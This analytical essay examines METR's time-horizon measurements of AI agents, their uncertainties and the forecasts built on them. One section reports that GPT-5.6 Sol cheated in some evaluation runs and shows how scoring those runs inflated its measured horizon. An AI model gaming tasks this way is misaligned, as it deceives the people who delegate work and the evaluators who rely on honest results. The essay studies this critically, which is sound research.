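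METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time suggests that the fast pace of 2024 and 2025 continued, which is important in itself, but it isn't evidence of further acceleration. METR's January estimates for models since 2024 were already 3.6 months on the old suite and 2.9 on the new one. Newsroom America and Faisal both report that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, which could make the new figure look like a slight speedup. The original finding was seven months, and four is roughly what METR later found for models released since 2023.

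Part of the speed-up since 2023 also comes from changing the tasks. METR found 20% faster progress on Time Horizon 1.1 than on 1.0, with largely the same models, because the estimated time horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It considers the new suite better overall, and the new doubling time of 131 days is within the error range of the old estimate (129 to 211 days).

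Fithian found that difficulty barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, which may explain a little more of the fast growth. The time horizon rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to an hour in February 2025. That is 3.9 doublings, or about one every 2.8 months, but nearly three of them fell within the 2-to-30-minute range. Any trend line that includes 2024 therefore counts some easy doublings.

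The November estimate can be checked roughly by hand. METR's best horizon was about one hour in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026, 20 months later. Since log2 of 27 is 4.75, that makes

20 months / 4.75 doublings ≈ 4.2 months per doubling

At 3.6 months per doubling, one hour would have grown to about 47 hours instead. There are several reasons why a fitted line and a pair of endpoints can disagree this much:

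- The line takes in every record-setting model, whereas the hand calculation gives all the weight to two of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own 95% range on Time Horizon 1.1 was 32 to 106 minutes, and a true starting value of 34 minutes would be enough to close the gap.
- METR plots models by release date. A model that came out two months before the November update would shorten the interval to 18 months and the answer to 3.8.
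- The starting point matters. From Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to 27 hours is 8.7 doublings in 32 months, or one every 3.7 months. From GPT-4, a year earlier, it is one every 5.1 months.

The two endpoints also come from different suites, which can badly distort the estimate over shorter periods. The same calculation for the rise from 12 hours (Opus 4.6, February 2026) to 27 hours (November) gives one doubling every 7.7 months, as if the rate of progress had suddenly halved. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, the bottom of its range, the doubling time is 3.8 months. The older suite could not measure Opus 4.6 precisely enough to determine how much better the November models are.

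Even so, the doubling time is less uncertain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler found that it changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis he tried. An error that makes all human times too long by the same factor raises every horizon by that factor and doesn't change the doubling time. He could not test whether METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. If so, the human times for those tasks would be too short, and horizons would be growing faster than METR's figures show.

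### What "a work week" means

Kinniment and colleagues measured a time horizon of up to 27 hours, about two thirds of a 40-hour work week, at a 50% success rate on tasks with checkable answers. This figure does not cover the judgment tasks in the same update. In November 2026 several news outlets made the larger claim that AI could now do a week's work. Faisal, citing The Information, wrote that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

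If such a model's success rate falls with task length as Opus 4.6's did, it would finish about 44% of 40-hour tasks, which are a full week's work. Under the constant-risk model, it would finish about 36%. The headline is therefore roughly right if "can finish" means "finishes about two times in five", but badly wrong if readers take it to mean that someone could hand over a week's work and expect to get it back done. The same two methods put the 80% horizon between 2.9 and 8.7 hours, so even the higher estimate is only about a working day.

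A 27-hour horizon comfortably clears pass mark A and falls slightly short of mark B. The shortfall is well within the margins of error METR has reported for earlier models, so it isn't certain that mark B was missed. Mark C, which requires 80% success at 40 hours, is still far off.

Kinniment and colleagues also found that models usually matched or beat the skilled humans who attempted the coding and optimisation tasks.

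### Why progress sped up

The usual explanation is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the approaches that scored well more likely. Because no person has to grade the attempts, a company can train a model on an enormous number of coding and mathematics problems. METR's tasks are mostly of the same kind, so this training should raise time horizons more than performance on other work. According to Newsroom America's summary of the November update, the method is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

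The timing fits this explanation fairly well. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested eight growth curves on four measures of AI ability. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. Three measures, including METR's horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out their working at length before answering. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

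The lines for METR's data are straight on a logarithmic scale, which would mean that the doubling time shortened once rather than continuing to shrink. But several upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, and Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate.

This test also cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Over the same few months, developers used more of it, trained models to reason in text and let them use far more computing power on each answer. Toby Ord has argued that this last change, known as inference scaling, drove most of the recent gains. The three are hard to separate because reinforcement learning also teaches models to make good use of a long chain of reasoning.

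Progress did not accelerate on Epoch AI's fourth measure, WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working machine learning code and no outside tools. One explanation is that developers have not directed much reinforcement learning at work under such tight limits. That would fit the idea that the acceleration seen elsewhere depends on what developers train for, but the evidence is weak because the benchmark had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

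More reinforcement learning did not produce a sudden jump either. Before GPT-5 came out, some arguments suggested that a large increase might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found these arguments reasonably compelling, but GPT-5 reached little more than two hours. He estimated doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before. Opus 4.6 reached the eight-hour mark when it came out six months later.

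METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used unusual access to the company to examine the newer proposal that AI is speeding up its own development. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's own research work probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

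AI's own research can't explain the shorter doubling times of 2024 and 2025, because the increase METR describes came afterwards, but its effect should be visible in the 2026 horizons. If progress had doubled in speed since October 2025, and horizons followed, the doubling time for new models should have fallen from around three and a half months to less than two. The public record shows no such fall. This is only weak evidence against a doubling in speed, because METR's comparison used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, and concerned one company's progress, while the horizon series covers public models from all companies. The suite also changed during the same period, so a real acceleration in 2026 could be hard to see in the time horizons.

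## Checking the measurements beyond one working day

METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the lower end the model would fail mark A, which requires eight hours, and at the upper end it would easily pass mark B. Ranges for earlier models usually extended about a factor of two in each direction.

### Too few long tasks

To find a horizon, an evaluator needs some tasks that the agent mostly passes and some that it mostly fails. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that once a model solves some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite, the results can't set an upper limit on estimates of its ability. Opus 4.6 had nearly reached that point. By Cotra's count, the suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR's total of 31 long tasks includes those of exactly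 eight hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours.

Coverage is worse above 16 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's article on METR's test of Claude Mythos Preview. METR therefore gives no precise figures for models that reach that range. Suppose an agent can do half of all tasks of that length and always fails the rest. On five such tasks chosen at random, it would have a 19% chance of passing at least four and the same chance of passing at most one. So more than a third of the time, its measured success rate would be at least 80% or at most 20%, when the true rate is 50%.

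METR runs each task several times, but the repeats add less information than independent runs would. If the runs were independent, an agent would pass every run or fail every run on about 60% of tasks. Fithian found that this happened on 83%. Six runs of one 20-hour task are therefore much weaker evidence than single runs of six different tasks. METR's ranges account for this because METR resamples whole task families and tasks as well as runs.

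A few tasks can also affect one model's measured horizon far more than those of other models. In its March 2026 analysis, METR recalculated every horizon without the 34 public tasks. Most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from the five RE-Bench tasks, where Opus 4.6 had done far better than Opus 4.5. On one of them, the success rate had gone from zero to 100%. Training on the public tasks would explain such a jump, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere. METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a small number of tasks can affect a model's horizon.

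Longer tasks would solve the problem, but they are expensive. Lee calculates that at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. About half of the attempts on METR's longer collections succeeded, so timing three successful attempts at one such task might require six attempts in total and cost $48,000. Many programmers would also have to quit their jobs to take part.

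### Human times that nobody measured

METR has no usable measurement of human time for 29% of its tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 96 tasks in HCAST and RE-Bench whose lengths come from timed attempts. The two collections contain 162 tasks, so 41% lack a measured time. The share rises to 84% among tasks of eight hours or more, the ones that matter for multi-day work.

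METR's March analysis estimated how large the errors are, partly from tasks that had both an estimate and a later timing. About 80% of single timed attempts were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. If a task is estimated at 40 hours, its true length is therefore probably between 10 and 160 hours, with about a one-in-five chance of falling outside that range. With successful attempts by three people, the factor of three shrinks to a little under two.

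Random errors of this kind probably inflate the longest horizons. Suppose twenty tasks each take ten hours, but random error puts the estimates for a few of them at 30 hours. Those few will then be among the longest tasks in the suite, and an agent that solves them will get credit for 30-hour work.

METR tried two corrections. In one, it capped every human time at eight hours, which lowered recent models' horizons by only 10–15%, so a few extreme overestimates of human time can't explain why those horizons are long. In the other, it added extra random error to the human times, measured how far the horizons moved, and extrapolated back to what they would be with no error. This gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, but the method is rough, and METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

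Counting failed human attempts has the opposite effect, raising horizons by 28–47% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. The table compares these changes for Opus 4.6. The last row applies ErnestScribbler's range to METR's published figure.

| Change to METR's analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Cap human times at 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Correct for random error in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
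| Leave out public tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leave out public tasks and correct for random error | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Count failed human attempts | 15 to 18 hours |

All of these figures are within METR's original range, though the lowest is barely inside it. None is near the 40 hours of mark B.

### Runs that break the rules

In June 2026, METR (2026) calculated three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same set of runs by changing only how it treated the runs in which the model had cheated.

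| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | — |

METR doesn't consider any of the three measurements robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, and whether the model passes mark B depends on which rule is used. Discarding the runs left no data on several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the upper limit is so high, at nearly six years of full-time work.

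Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense when judging autonomy, because someone who delegates a job wants it done. But this may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the task instructions affect how often models cheat, so another evaluator with stricter instructions could get a different time horizon for the same model.

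METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

### Two reanalyses

METR's method treats the human time for each task as exactly known. In his November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler allowed for the small number of people behind each time, the failed attempts and the tasks that no one had finished, then carried the uncertainty through to the horizons and the doubling time. The confidence intervals for horizons widened by only 14%, presumably because random errors on different tasks largely cancel out. Errors in the same direction across all tasks could still shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, though the doubling time moved by less than 10%.

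Fithian's October reanalysis showed that difficulty for an AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so doubling the time does not always require the same increase in ability. To check that this flattening was real, Fithian fitted the curves to four fifths of the task families at a time and predicted results on the rest. Curves with the flattening predicted better than METR's best straight-line alternative on all 12 measures of accuracy, although many of the differences were small compared with their margins of error. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the curves were nearly the same as the straight-line version.

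This is reassuring about horizons of a few hours but gives little evidence about horizons of several days. The data stop at 30 hours, and Fithian sees no reason why the same straight line should continue for longer tasks. Going from 40 hours to 80 might be as easy as going from 5 minutes to 10, or much harder than any doubling so far. Nobody can tell without a good number of tasks in that range.

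The horizons at 80% success are disputed separately. Jonas Moss's *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a February 2026 post, argues that METR's figures are about ten times too long, which would cut the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 70 minutes to about seven. METR's own checks mostly suggest that the figures are too short. Correcting for random error in the human times raised the figure by 9%, and some alternative curves doubled it. Fithian's curves also make a tenfold error hard to believe, because they allow tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty and still come out close to the straight-line version for the strongest models. Opus 4.6 is far from mark C on either side's estimate.

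### The case against the graph

In *Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's measurements of how long tasks take people are too poor to support any meaningful conclusion. He estimates that METR had about three successful timings per task. METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks, and some of them supplied times for several tasks. Witkin considers this sample far too small and biased to represent software engineers in general.

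Witkin also objects that METR paid by the hour, which rewards slowness. METR offered a bonus to the fastest person on each task, but he thinks most people had little chance of winning it. This objection seems weaker than the one about sampling. The bonus equalled the hourly rate multiplied by everyone's average time, so on a task that took eight hours on average, it was worth about eight hours' pay. Taking an extra hour on such a task would pay off only if it reduced the chance of winning by less than about 12.5 percentage points. A contractor who finished early could presumably also start another paid task.

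His best evidence that the times are too long is METR's finding that the maintainers of its code worked 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors. If the same gap applied to the whole suite, Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would be between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of a maintainer's time. That is an extreme case, because maintainers know the specific code as well as the field. But it may be the more relevant comparison for someone deciding whether an agent can replace an established member of a research team.

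Witkin also worries about contamination, since models may have seen some of the tasks or their solutions during training. He matched 35 of the task families in METR's original suite to the risk ratings in the HCAST paper. Eleven contained tasks with public solutions, and another ten contained tasks that were public. METR recalculated the horizons without public tasks, and the results suggest that most don't depend on contamination. However, METR removed only 34 tasks, fewer than Witkin's criteria would exclude.

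People often reply to Witkin that a constant error in the human times wouldn't change the doubling time. He answers that the error probably isn't constant, because a specialist can't do a one-minute task much faster than anyone else but might finish a long one in a fraction of the time. METR's times would then be most inflated for the longest tasks, and real progress would be slower than the graph suggests.

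Thomas Kwa, lead author on METR's original paper, responded to this kind of criticism in his January 2026 note for METR. He agreed that the horizons are imprecise and wrote that he did not know whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He said the paper's main purpose was to estimate the long-run trend rather than any one model's horizon. METR had tested the effect of random errors in the human times and found it minimal. He thought that even errors that grow with task length would not change the doubling time much, because task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000.

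A rough calculation supports Kwa on the long-run trend. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings. If the times for the shortest tasks are right and those for the longest are five times too long, 2.3 of those doublings are spurious, and a doubling time of 7 months should be about 8.5. The same error matters much more over a short period. The rise from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is only 4.75 doublings. If the times at the upper end were five times too long relative to those at the lower end, the doubling time over those 20 months would be 8.2 months instead of 4.2.

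Kwa concedes a version of this point, which he credits to Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could make METR misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. No plausible error in the human times would explain away the rapid growth over several years, so Witkin goes too far in saying that the graph supports no meaningful conclusion. His criticism is much stronger against the recent acceleration, and against any claim that a model's time horizon has reached a particular number of hours.

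Witkin also points out that METR's confidence intervals leave out errors in the human times, and he expects the intervals for those times to be enormous. ErnestScribbler's 14% suggests that random error in the times adds little to the uncertainty in the horizons. But finding out whether METR's contractors as a group were slower than the people an agent might replace would require timing a different group of people, because METR's own data can't show it.

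One commenter on the article cited METR's follow-up work, which found similar trends outside software. In a reply on Transformer, Witkin argued that those benchmarks have the same faults: annotators guessed how long many of the tasks take humans, and AI developers train their models for all the benchmarks. These shared faults are a good reason not to treat the agreement between benchmarks as independent confirmation.

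### Reading a new claim

These questions apply to any announcement that an agent has a horizon of several days:

1. Does the figure refer to human time? If it is the time the agent ran, it isn't a horizon.
2. How many tasks in the suite are longer than the claimed horizon, and how many of them did the agent fail? If there are only a few, or it failed almost none, the suite can't put an upper limit on the horizon.
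3. How many of the long tasks did people finish under timed conditions? For METR's newest suite, most of the human times are estimates, and an estimated 40-hour task may well take ten.
4. Does the stated range include systematic error in the human times? METR's ranges have not. Applying ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 to the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues measured gives 12 to 62 hours, so the figure alone can't settle whether a model passes mark B.
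5. How did the evaluator score runs that broke the rules? The horizon to use is the one that counts them as failures. If another rule multiplies it several times over, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, neither figure is reliable.
6. Does the result survive without the public tasks, and without any single task?
7. What is the 80% horizon? With the slope METR fitted for Opus 4.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of only about four.
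8. Did the evaluator use the same suite for the older model in the comparison? If not, some of the apparent progress may come from the new tasks.

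## Projecting the trend to weeks and months

If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, one line of arithmetic gives the wait for a longer one:

months to wait = d × log2(k × L / h)

Here d is the doubling time in months, and h is today's 50% horizon and L the task length that agents have to reach, both in hours of human time. The factor k adjusts for stricter tests and harder kinds of work. If an agent's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, it needs a 50% horizon of 200 hours to succeed at 80% of 40-hour tasks, so k is 5. If horizons on some kind of work are a tenth as long as on METR's software tasks, k is 10. If that work also requires 80% success, k is the product of the two factors.

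With the 27 hours and 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues measured, the wait for a 40-hour horizon is

3.6 × log2(40 / 27) ≈ 3.6 × 0.57 ≈ 2 months

A working month of 167 hours is 2.6 doublings away, which would take about 9.5 months at the newer rate, or about 18 months at the older rate of one doubling every seven months.

| Target | k | Wait at 3.6 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
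|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours at 50% (mark B) | 1 | 2 months | 4 months |
| 80 hours at 50% | 1 | 6 months | 11 months |
| 167 hours at 50% | 1 | 9.5 months | 18 months |
| 40 hours at 80% (mark C) | 5 | 10 months | 20 months |
| 40 hours at 80% (mark C) | 10 | 14 months | 27 months |
| 167 hours at 80% | 10 | 21 months | 42 months |

Mark C appears twice because the 50% time horizon was about five times as long as the 80% horizon in METR's original paper, but ten times as long for Claude Opus 4.6.

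A k of 10 adds 3.3 doublings to any target, which takes 12 months at the fast rate and 23 at the slow one. Similarly, Kwa and colleagues wrote in 2025 that even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead in under a decade to agents that complete a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. For research, k could be well above 10.

There has been a long argument over whether a given model's horizon is 12 hours or 27, but the answer affects the forecast less than whether the recent pace will last. If the true horizon is 2.3 times higher or lower than 27 hours, every date moves by about four months at the fast rate. If the doubling time is twice as long as assumed, every wait in the table doubles.

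Kwa and colleagues chose one month as their target partly because new employees take about that long to start being useful. An agent that can handle a month-long task might be able to learn a company's code and habits, as a new employee does, and then do work that depends on that knowledge.

### Which date to count from

METR fits its trend to release dates, so the wait runs from the release of the measured model to the release of one with the longer horizon. Counting from the day METR publishes a result makes every forecast too late. If the 27-hour model came out two months before the November update, the trend puts the 40-hour horizon in late November 2026 rather than late January 2027, and the month-long horizon in early July 2027 rather than early September.

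Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026 and released it on April 7, according to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. METR added it to its public list on May 8, so Anthropic's staff had the model for ten weeks before the public saw a measurement of it. Going by this case, a company would have an agent that can complete month-long tasks a month or two before the date the formula gives, and METR would confirm it at least a month after that date.

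### How earlier forecasts turned out

Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would reach a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031, with a central estimate of mid-2029. They thought horizons on their tasks were unlikely to be doubling much more slowly than every eight months. If growth instead followed the 2024–2025 trend, they estimated a 50% chance of reaching one month in 2027 or even late 2026, but they had little confidence in that trend, which was based on seven models.

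The faster trend has fit the data better. At the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, the one-hour horizon of March 2025 would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026. Doubling every 143 days, the paper's estimate from 2024 models, would have brought it to 19 hours. METR measured 27 hours, though on a different task suite. That measurement puts agents about a year ahead of the long-run trend. Even if growth slowed to seven-month doublings now, a month-long horizon would arrive around May 2028, slightly before the paper's range begins.

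In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt expected the time horizon to double every 170 days and reach two weeks around the start of 2028. Starting from GPT-5's original score of 2 hours 17 minutes, that rate gives about 15 hours by November 2026, well short of 27 hours. But METR later remeasured GPT-5 at 3 hours 34 minutes on its second suite, and starting from that score, the same rate gives 24 hours. His growth rate was nearly right, and most of the error came from the starting point.

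He also gave a 25% chance that agents would reach 80% success on month-long tasks by the start of 2028, which would have required doublings every 96 days from GPT-5 onward. If the best public models have an 80% horizon of three to nine hours, they need four to six more doublings in a little over 13 months, or one every 2.3 to 3.1 months. That pace is only slightly faster than METR's current estimate, so the outcome now looks less remote.

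Cotra's forecasts show the risk of reacting to a single surprising model. In January 2026, her median forecast for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. She had extrapolated a trend to a little under 20 hours, then raised the estimate in case the recent speed-up was real. Seven weeks later, after Opus 4.6 had scored 12 hours, she called her January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

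METR's November measurement of 27 hours is very close to the forecast she abandoned. Getting from 27 hours to 100 by the end of December would take nearly two doublings in six weeks. Her revised guess was reasonable if Opus 4.6 really had a 12-hour horizon, since ten more months of growth at 3.6 months per doubling would bring it to about 80 hours. Starting from 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's range for that model, the same growth would bring it to only 36. She had noted how uncertain the measurement was, but when a forecast starts from a single model, any error in that model's measurement carries through in full. Her guess was also about what agents could actually do, which METR might not be able to measure.

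Most forecasters underestimated AI progress, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Most members of one forecasting panel expected the 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress most. Todd's own forecasts in early 2025 were also too low. He could not tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would continue, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

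Company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted would take six months took six to 18. That is a useful correction to apply to Amodei, who wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that Anthropic went further in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027.

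Whether Anthropic's forecast is right on the autonomy requirement alone depends on the pass mark. The trend reaches mark B, a 40-hour horizon at 50% success on checkable software tasks, at about the time Anthropic named, so the company may turn out to be right by that mark. At the fast rate, the trend reaches mark C between mid-2027 and early 2028 if the 80% horizon is between a third and a tenth of the 50% horizon. Amodei's own wording is harder to score because "could" allows for almost any outcome.

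### Why growth might speed up

Kwa and colleagues note that a future AGI could technically have an infinite time horizon, meaning that no task a person can do would be too long for it. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if such a system is ever to exist, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

Doubling times could shorten as tasks get longer because long tasks require mostly the same skills. Someone who can run a three-month project can probably run a six-month one, whereas someone who can write a single function may have no idea how to build a program. After a certain point, each doubling of task length should require less new ability than the one before. People disagree about where that point is. ryan_greenblatt thinks it comes at a few months for humans, rather than a day or a week, and later still for AI. In 2025 he gave a 10–15% chance that this effect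 would halve the average doubling time before agents reached 80% success on month-long tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave it about 35%.

The choice between the two views makes surprisingly little difference to forecasts for weeks and months. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

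3.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 36 months

so the horizon passes every finite length within three years. But it reaches one month only about three weeks sooner than under steady growth. The table compares this with steady growth and with doublings that each take 10% longer, using a k of 10 for the 80% target.

| Each doubling takes | Wait for 167 hours at 50% | Wait for one working year at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 8.7 months | 23 months |
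| The same time | 9.5 months | 34 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 10.3 months | 53 months |

METR has little direct evidence so far that the trend is faster than exponential. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, it found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one, which would reach infinity at a finite date. The doubling time has since shortened, though perhaps only once.

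Growth could also speed up as AI does more of the research that improves AI. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks this feedback into three stages. More capable models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. The loop accelerates only if all three stages are strong enough. The middle stage might fail because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and extra labour can't replace it indefinitely.

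Davidson concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI labour had already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running short of computing power. This rules out the strongest version of the objection, but computing power could still become the limit later, which he had always found more plausible. If the horizon's doubling time did fall by half, to 1.8 months, a month-long horizon would be less than five months away.

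### Why growth might slow down

Reinforcement learning probably drove much of the recent speed-up, but it may not keep doing so. Companies initially used little computing power for it compared with the rest of training, so they could increase it many times over without greatly raising the total cost. Once it takes up a large share of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. ryan_greenblatt raised the possibility that more reinforcement learning on the same underlying model produces diminishing gains. He noted that GPT-5 probably did not use a much better underlying model than its predecessors, so OpenAI may have had few other good ways to improve it at the time.

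Total computing power can't keep growing at its recent rate forever either. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt expected it to start slowing in about four years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, also expected slower growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers, which would slow progress before counting any help from AI. Kwa and colleagues thought better algorithms might partly offset a slowdown in computing power. If the present trend continues, a slowdown that begins in 2029 would come too late to affect the month-long horizon, but it could delay the year-long horizons that forecasters associate with automating whole jobs.

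Computing power may also explain some of the progress that METR attributed to AI's own research. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that computing power for experiments is a likely driver of the acceleration at Anthropic. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but companies also use a lot of computing power to test ideas. If Tadepalli is right, the acceleration should last only while computing power for experiments keeps growing quickly.

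Naam argues that progress on real work is already slower than METR's chart implies. At 80% success, OpenAI's horizon on its internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predict. The formula treats k as constant, but if agents improve more slowly on real work than on benchmarks, k grows every month and the formula's dates are too early.

However, part of the widening gap comes from the extrapolation he uses. It gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes. METR's November measurement found a horizon of roughly that length at 50% success. The 80% horizon is probably between three and nine hours, which would make the gap about 15- to 45-fold. The slow growth in OpenAI's internal figure is harder to dismiss, but it covers only four months.

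METR has seen no slowdown in its own data. It doesn't try to predict one by fitting an S-shaped curve to the trend, because such a curve looks exponential until it begins to level off, and tiny changes in the data would lead to very different estimates of its ceiling.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, the group's estimate was 70–90%.

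The AI Futures Project's coding forecasts concern a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version of its current model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), predicted this milestone from METR's time horizons. A forecaster using that method has to decide how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs and whether horizons will double faster along the way.

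Neither choice has much evidence behind it. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut his median requirement from an 80% horizon of three years to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The other choice, whether successive doublings get easier or harder, matters even more. Changing the one model setting that controls it can move the Automated Coder's arrival anywhere from 2028 to 2050. With one team member's other settings, purely exponential growth gave an arrival date of 2035. Reaching a year-long horizon takes nine or ten more doublings, so even a small change in difficulty from one doubling to the next adds up.

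In August 2026, the group gave time horizons less weight for these two reasons and adopted a measure called coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially, since an uplift of one means that AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo's median values were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20 for an Automated Coder. The calculation has the same form as the one for time horizons:

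5 × log2((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The required speed-up is much less uncertain than the required horizon, but the current speed-up is still uncertain. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in an April survey, while an earlier METR study found a speed-up of only 4–20%. METR thought its figure was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

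The full model also included growing automation of AI research and, with a lower weight, AI companies' revenue. The three forecasters used their judgment to adjust the model's results and gave these dates for the Automated Coder.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
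| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. Kokotajlo's median had been late 2029 only eight months before.

Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts again on November 10. They all now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher, their milestone for replacing human researchers, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all mental work before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster among them, gave only a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029.

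The main cause of the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of a twofold acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues translate into progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings. If METR is right, the group was mistaken in December 2025 when it pushed back its forecast for full coding automation by three to five years, largely because it expected less help from AI before that point.

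Lifland and colleagues projected a date from the 1.7 in several ways. Extrapolating the recent improvement in research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating the speed-ups that staff report gave mid-2028. Among runs of their main model that matched METR's estimate, the median date was February 2027, but it moved later when they also required a smaller effect in May 2026.

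Several of these methods start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they were independent. Lifland and colleagues warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, although they doubt that these would change the main conclusions. They also couldn't establish why their August model had been wrong. Their most important source, METR's assessment of Anthropic, depends on evidence that the company mostly redacted and that staff at both organisations were unsure how to interpret.

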